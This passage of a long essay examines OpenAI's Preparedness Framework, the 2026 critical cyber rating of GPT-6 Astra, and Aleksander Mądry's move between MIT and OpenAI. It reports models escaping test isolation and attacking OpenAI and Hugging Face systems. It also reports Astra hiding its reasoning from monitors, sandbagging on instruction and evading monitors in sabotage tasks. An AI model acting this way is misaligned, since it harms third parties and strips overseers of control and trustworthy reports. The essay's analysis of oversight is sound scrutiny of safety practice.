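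That difference may have affected Astra's rating. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and described the evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results are strong evidence about well-protected systems, but no such set of tests could establish success against *all* software. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have had more room to argue that Astra did not meet the first condition.

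It would also have been easy to wait. Instead OpenAI acted when it could not exclude the critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed it. That is the reverse of its position in February, when it had treated the lack of a good test for long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply safeguards. The August decision is much closer to the standard of evidence Mądry had set in 2023. Over the following weeks, the rating led to:

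- stricter security for Astra, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection of the weights;
- a pause in internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements;
- monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation;
- plans for testing by government agencies and selected AI safety organisations;
- further training to refuse harmful hacking requests, with stricter limits for accounts that seemed risky;
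- restriction of the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

It is less clear whether this satisfied the framework. At the Critical level, OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It halted only some of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the necessary controls by then, and it did describe them in public. But the framework's appendix sets out safeguards only for the High level, so outsiders had no previously agreed Critical standard to compare them with.

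OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. The 2023 design had also allowed the release of a model that was critical before mitigation.

The published figures for those measures are averages. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, since $1-0.915^{10}\approx 0.59$. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate classifiers and monitoring. Still, a robustness researcher would want to know how well the whole system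 withstood the strongest attack and what resources that attack required, a measure OpenAI itself had proposed in 2025.

OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the restrictions would also stop defenders from doing some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

### When the test does the damage

Weeks before the Astra announcement, other OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the evaluations used reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved.

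A capable AI agent can do real harm while it is being tested. To test the worst case, testers remove the agent's refusals, supply the best tools and set difficult goals, so the more faithfully they follow the method, the more dangerous the agent they are running. Worst-case testing did not carry this danger when Mądry's field developed it, because an attack on an image classifier, however strong, only produces wrong labels on the researcher's own computer.

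OpenAI later said that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the breach. That is reassuring about its products, but a worst-case capability test has to run without many of those safeguards. Testers therefore have to rely on isolation and monitoring outside the model, and these need to be strong enough for the greatest capability the test might reveal.

OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). "You should expect the unexpected," he said. Yet OpenAI had described something very similar in the 2025 framework. Beside the High level for cybersecurity, it warned that a model able to act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxing or monitoring,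 and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. However, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy only as a Research Category, which was secondary, and required safeguards against misaligned High-level models only for large-scale internal use.

OpenAI quickly paused some training for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitoring rules again put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

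OpenAI also built a test from the incident, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the breach occurred. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but another result makes it harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. They still matter for worst-case testing, because a weak attack already makes a model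 look safer than it is, and a model that can hide its ability could lower the score further without the testers noticing.

### An approach beyond the framework

On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", covering training as well as deployment. Reporters who attended a briefing that day described the plan more bluntly. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* the company is already rewriting the document, and The Next Web added that outside organisations would take part. (The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

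In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the critical level. The rewrite came too late for that, because Astra reached the critical level and went on sale under the old version.

Parts of the new approach appeared in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies make about risk. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. A safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer before training continues, whereas the 2023 rules mostly took effect only once a test or forecast showed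 danger.

Outside checking, which OpenAI had promised in 2023 and made optional in 2025, also returned in a new form. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out OpenAI's protections from research to public release. By early December 2026, however, OpenAI had not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version, which had no safeguard standard for a critical model, was still current.

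## How did outside observers judge the move from university to frontier lab?

Outside observers have argued about how much power Mądry had at OpenAI, and have said very little about the research that made his name.

When OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, one of Mądry's colleagues shared the news online and urged people to apply. The colleague praised Mądry and his first recruits, and expected the team to be among the most important at OpenAI for reducing the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). One reader of the announcement was surprised that such a narrow team would write OpenAI's scaling policy. The reader thought such a policy consists mainly of big commitments about when to train and release models, and might require a company to stop scaling up for months or years. The reader hoped OpenAI would give the team enough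 power to write a strong policy.

Two months later, Axios used OpenAI's phrase "scientific approach" in its headline about the framework. A professor on leave from MIT was a natural choice to present such a plan, and his title lent it some seriousness. But readers could not tell from his title whether anyone at OpenAI would have to listen to him. Under the framework, his team reported but did not make the decisions. The later criticism was closer to the reader's worry than to the colleague's praise.

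### The 2024 reassignment

In July 2024, about nine months after announcing the team, OpenAI moved the team's head, Mądry, to a different job. The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* (2024) reported that the company had told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", doing fundamental work on reasoning. Someone who had seen the announcement told the publication that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

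Altman confirmed the move on X and called Mądry's new research project very important. Reuters quoted him as saying that two OpenAI executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". Tejal Patwardhan, who had been on the team from the start and knew its tests, would manage much of its work, according to a source cited in another Reuters story.

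The press was less kind than Altman about Mądry's reassignment. In a story carried by NBC Connecticut, CNBC wrote that OpenAI had "removed" him and noted that less than a week later, a group of Democratic senators sent Altman a letter with questions about how OpenAI was handling safety concerns. OpenAI had made its decision before the letter was sent, so the timing proves little, even if it looks bad. CNBC also reported that Mądry would still do core safety work in his new job.

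The two accounts can largely be reconciled. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that autumn, so reasoning was close to the centre of the company's plans, and many researchers would have seen the new job as a promotion. But Mądry, the person most closely identified with the framework, no longer ran the tests of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had taken him off the work of applying the framework seven months after publishing it. Anyone who had seen his appointment as a sign of the company's commitment had reason to be disappointed.

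Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August 2024. According to its sources, the company had allowed just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. OpenAI released the model in May, when Mądry was still head of Preparedness and the framework was five months old. If the sources are right, testers had little time even with a professor in charge. In October, Miles Brundage said that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams.

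### Later heads of Preparedness

In May 2024, OpenAI put Mądry on a new Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board on critical decisions. The committee included several directors, among them Altman, and five members of staff: Mądry, Weng, John Schulman (a co-founder of OpenAI), Matt Knight (the head of security) and Jakub Pachocki (by then chief scientist). Obsolete found that, of these five, only Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar roles by April 2025.

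Candela had also stepped down as head of Preparedness by then, after at most about nine months. That is a short time in a job that involves forecasting how dangerous later models will be, and someone who leaves so soon does not have to explain forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

Weng also left OpenAI and later worked at the start-up Thinking Machines. In July 2026 she rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*. The 2025 framework tracks recursive self-improvement as a danger, under the name "AI self-improvement".

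Mądry stayed in research until May 2026, when he announced he was leaving OpenAI after three years. He planned a new venture to study the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report by The Verge. Because he was changing subject, his departure gives critics less material for criticism than a resignation over safety would have.

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

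In July 2026 OpenAI was reorganising its safety work again, merging it with research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, placed this in "a long line of safety exits and team disbandments".

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), summarising the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Dent (2026) gave a similar account in *OpenAI Reportedly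 Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*, also based on the newspaper's report.

The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added this reply to the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

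Despite the denial, both sides say that separate people are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether those people and their staff still make up a team. An OpenAI job advert, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, describes Preparedness as a working team within the company's Safety Systems group, but the advert is undated, so it can't settle the matter.

Whether somebody considers the risks together matters more than the word "team". Each of OpenAI's three subject leaders covers one of the three Tracked Categories in the 2025 framework. That arrangement could work well for a rule in which the worst category decides, since each leader can measure one category and report the result. It works less well for dangers that build up across categories, which SaferAI had warned about, because each leader could correctly report that a model passes even if the combined danger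 is too high. Constantin complained that no single team now "holds the whole picture". If OpenAI's description is accurate, that responsibility falls to Jain, and outsiders would need to know how much time and how many staff Jain has for it.

### Mądry's students at OpenAI

Jain did a doctorate at MIT under Mądry and then led the OpenAI team that trains released models to be safe and reliable. At least one other of Mądry's doctoral graduates, who researched robust and reliable machine learning, has worked at the company. One of these graduates was responsible for the Preparedness work after Mądry left.

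It is harder to say whether these people brought adversarial thinking with them. Saachi Jain's page on dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists an MIT thesis, *A Data-Based Perspective on Model Reliability*, and a 2024 paper with Mądry and others on "subgroup robustness". That term usually means how well a model does on the group of cases it handles worst.

Suppose a program reads X-rays correctly for 98% of 900 adults and 60% of 100 children. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, which sounds good despite the poor result for children. Researchers who work on subgroup robustness try to raise accuracy for the worst-served group, in this case the children. Like researchers who study adversarial examples, they distrust averages, but they study errors that occur without an attacker.

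According to Jain's home page, the doctorate was mostly about how models represent data and how to find the biases this creates. At OpenAI, Jain co-wrote *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on training a model to answer risky requests safely instead of simply refusing them. This work is closer to building a defence than to attacking one. So there was a pathway from Mądry's group to OpenAI's safety leadership, but it is better evidence of who the company hired than of how it tests its models. Jain also joined too late for the move to be evidence about the 2023 text, and no known account of the drafting mentions Jain.

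### The return in November 2026

Mądry's departure was brief. On 1 November 2026, Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI. "To czas daleko idącej ostrożności"* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work on the dangers of AI alongside Pachocki. The headline means "A Pole returns to the AI giant. 'This is a time for far-reaching caution'".

The next day, the same outlet ran a story about his warnings, *"Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026). Its title quotes Pachocki's essay on the pace of AI development, in which he feared that "nobody is prepared". In a third story, *"Ktoś straci pieniądze". Polak z OpenAI o ryzyku bańki* (2026), Mądry discussed the risk of an investment bubble in AI, so he had not entirely dropped economics.

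His return weakens the idea that OpenAI pushed out a safety leader who was in the way. A company that wanted him gone would hardly have taken him back to work on its most dangerous problems, and he would have had little reason to accept. But the reports say he will work with the chief scientist, Pachocki, and don't say he will run Preparedness again, so his influence may depend more on their long friendship than on formal power. Outsiders will find that influence difficult to judge because it leaves few documents.

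### Kolter and Carlini

Two other robustness researchers took quite different jobs at AI companies. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked on defences with mathematical guarantees and on automated ways to get past a language model's refusals. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024. That September, OpenAI announced that he would chair the Safety and Security Committee and that Altman was no longer a member. The company said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed.

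The Associated Press profiled him a year later. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, suggested that he might have one of the most important roles in the technology industry. On paper he has two things that Mądry lacked as head of Preparedness, which are a place on the board and a main job somewhere else. He can oppose a release without risking his salary at Carnegie Mellon. On the other hand, a director sees what the staff choose to show, and Mądry could run a test himself if he doubted the result. (One of Kolter's doctoral students also does safety research at OpenAI, so MIT is not the only university where robustness researchers have trained the company's staff.)

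Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the 2019 guidelines on testing defences, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. He had already spent years in industry, so his move did not take a professor from a university. He was hired to do research, without the managerial duties that Mądry had, so the criticism that a safety leader lacks authority does not apply to him.

The three cases show that academics who join AI labs can have quite different roles. A company can employ someone to find flaws, to run the process that decides what to do about them, or to overrule its managers. Mądry's title suggested the second role to the public, and some readers may have thought it meant the third.

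### Arguments for working inside a lab

Mądry had moved because he wanted to influence how AI affects society, and working at OpenAI gave him access to models that helped him do so. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, while Mądry's team had, for its biology study, a version that did not refuse requests. A university group would have needed OpenAI to agree to supply that model to run the same study.

A researcher inside a company can also find a problem in time to fix it before release, whereas an outsider might find it a month after launch, when criminals may already have used it. This advantage depends on the company allowing enough time, so the nine days reported for GPT-4o weaken the argument.

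Academics still find the offer attractive. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in mathematics. Minutes later he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Tsimerman is known for number theory, which has no obvious connection to testing AI models. OpenAI evidently thinks that exceptional technical ability is useful in safety work, whatever the field. OpenAI had hired Mądry three years earlier, so Tsimerman's move is weak evidence about that appointment, but it fits the possibility that OpenAI wanted a very good scientist more than a specialist in robustness.

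### Arguments against

Tiku reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. Some industry observers worried that corporate backing can distort how researchers approach their work. These economists study AI's effect on jobs, but the worry is at least as serious for safety tests. The company controls which results the public sees, however honest its researchers are. Even Steven Adler, who had once worked on OpenAI's tests, could not tell whether the company was keeping its fine-tuning promise.

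Employees may also lose their jobs for speaking up. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI defended the decision, citing a "breach of trust". An outsider can't say who was right without knowing what the researchers did. But a tenured professor can make the same accusation about a company and go on teaching. A professor on leave at a company, as Mądry was in 2023, is in between because he has a university job to return to but must also keep the company's secrets.

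David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026) covers his resignation. Robinson thought his former colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning, but wrote that the company was failing to take the care he believed necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

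This criticism applies to more than weak managers. Robinson said OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", a critical description of the iterative deployment that Mądry had recommended in 2023. He argued, in effect, that some errors have become too serious to learn from, and pointed to OpenAI's failure to contain its own models during testing.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

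Good evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from the same week. Constantin noted that the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests, which is the kind of decision the 2023 framework was meant to produce. Mądry was away from OpenAI at the time. The tests seem to have influenced the launch decision more in October 2026, after a public breach and with no star professor in charge of them, than they reportedly did with GPT-4o. This suggests that a safety team's authority depends less on its leader's reputation than on how much the company has to fear from ignoring the team. But one shelved launch is not much to generalise from.

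Silicon Valley has hired leading computer scientists and physicists for decades, and Tiku described AI companies now "raiding" philosophy, economics and public policy departments too. When a professor leaves, the university may lose a research group and the students that group would have trained.

Mądry's case supports this only in part. He took leave from MIT without giving up his chair, and press reports still called him an MIT professor in November 2026. His group continued after he left, since Jain finished a doctorate under him in 2024, the year after Mądry joined OpenAI. But at least two of the group's graduates then followed him to the company. Universities might count that as a success, since part of their role is to place students in important jobs. For public testing of AI models, the move is more clearly a loss, because an employee of an AI company has fewer reasons, and sometimes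 no permission, to publish an attack on the company's models.

### The missing argument about robustness

Almost none of these commentators asked whether Mądry's research suited him to the job. Reporters in 2024 described him as a safety leader, a professor or an ally of Altman. Critics of his reassignment would have had the same complaint if OpenAI had moved an expert on biosecurity or nuclear accidents.

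One remark comes somewhat closer. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the researcher described a large divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers and said the two groups must bridge it. The researcher was responding to AI models that had behaved dangerously in tests. Mądry's old field, which draws on computer security, is one place where the two groups had already met. If the divide was still that large three years after he set up the Preparedness team, hiring one person from that field had not closed it.

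The history of robustness research also bears on the argument about independence, although neither side has made much use of it. The people who built the thirteen defences that Mądry and others broke in 2020 had not attacked their own work as well as somebody else could. That is a reason for a company to hire people who are good at breaking systems, and a stronger reason to let in people it doesn't employ, as OpenAI announced it would in November 2026.
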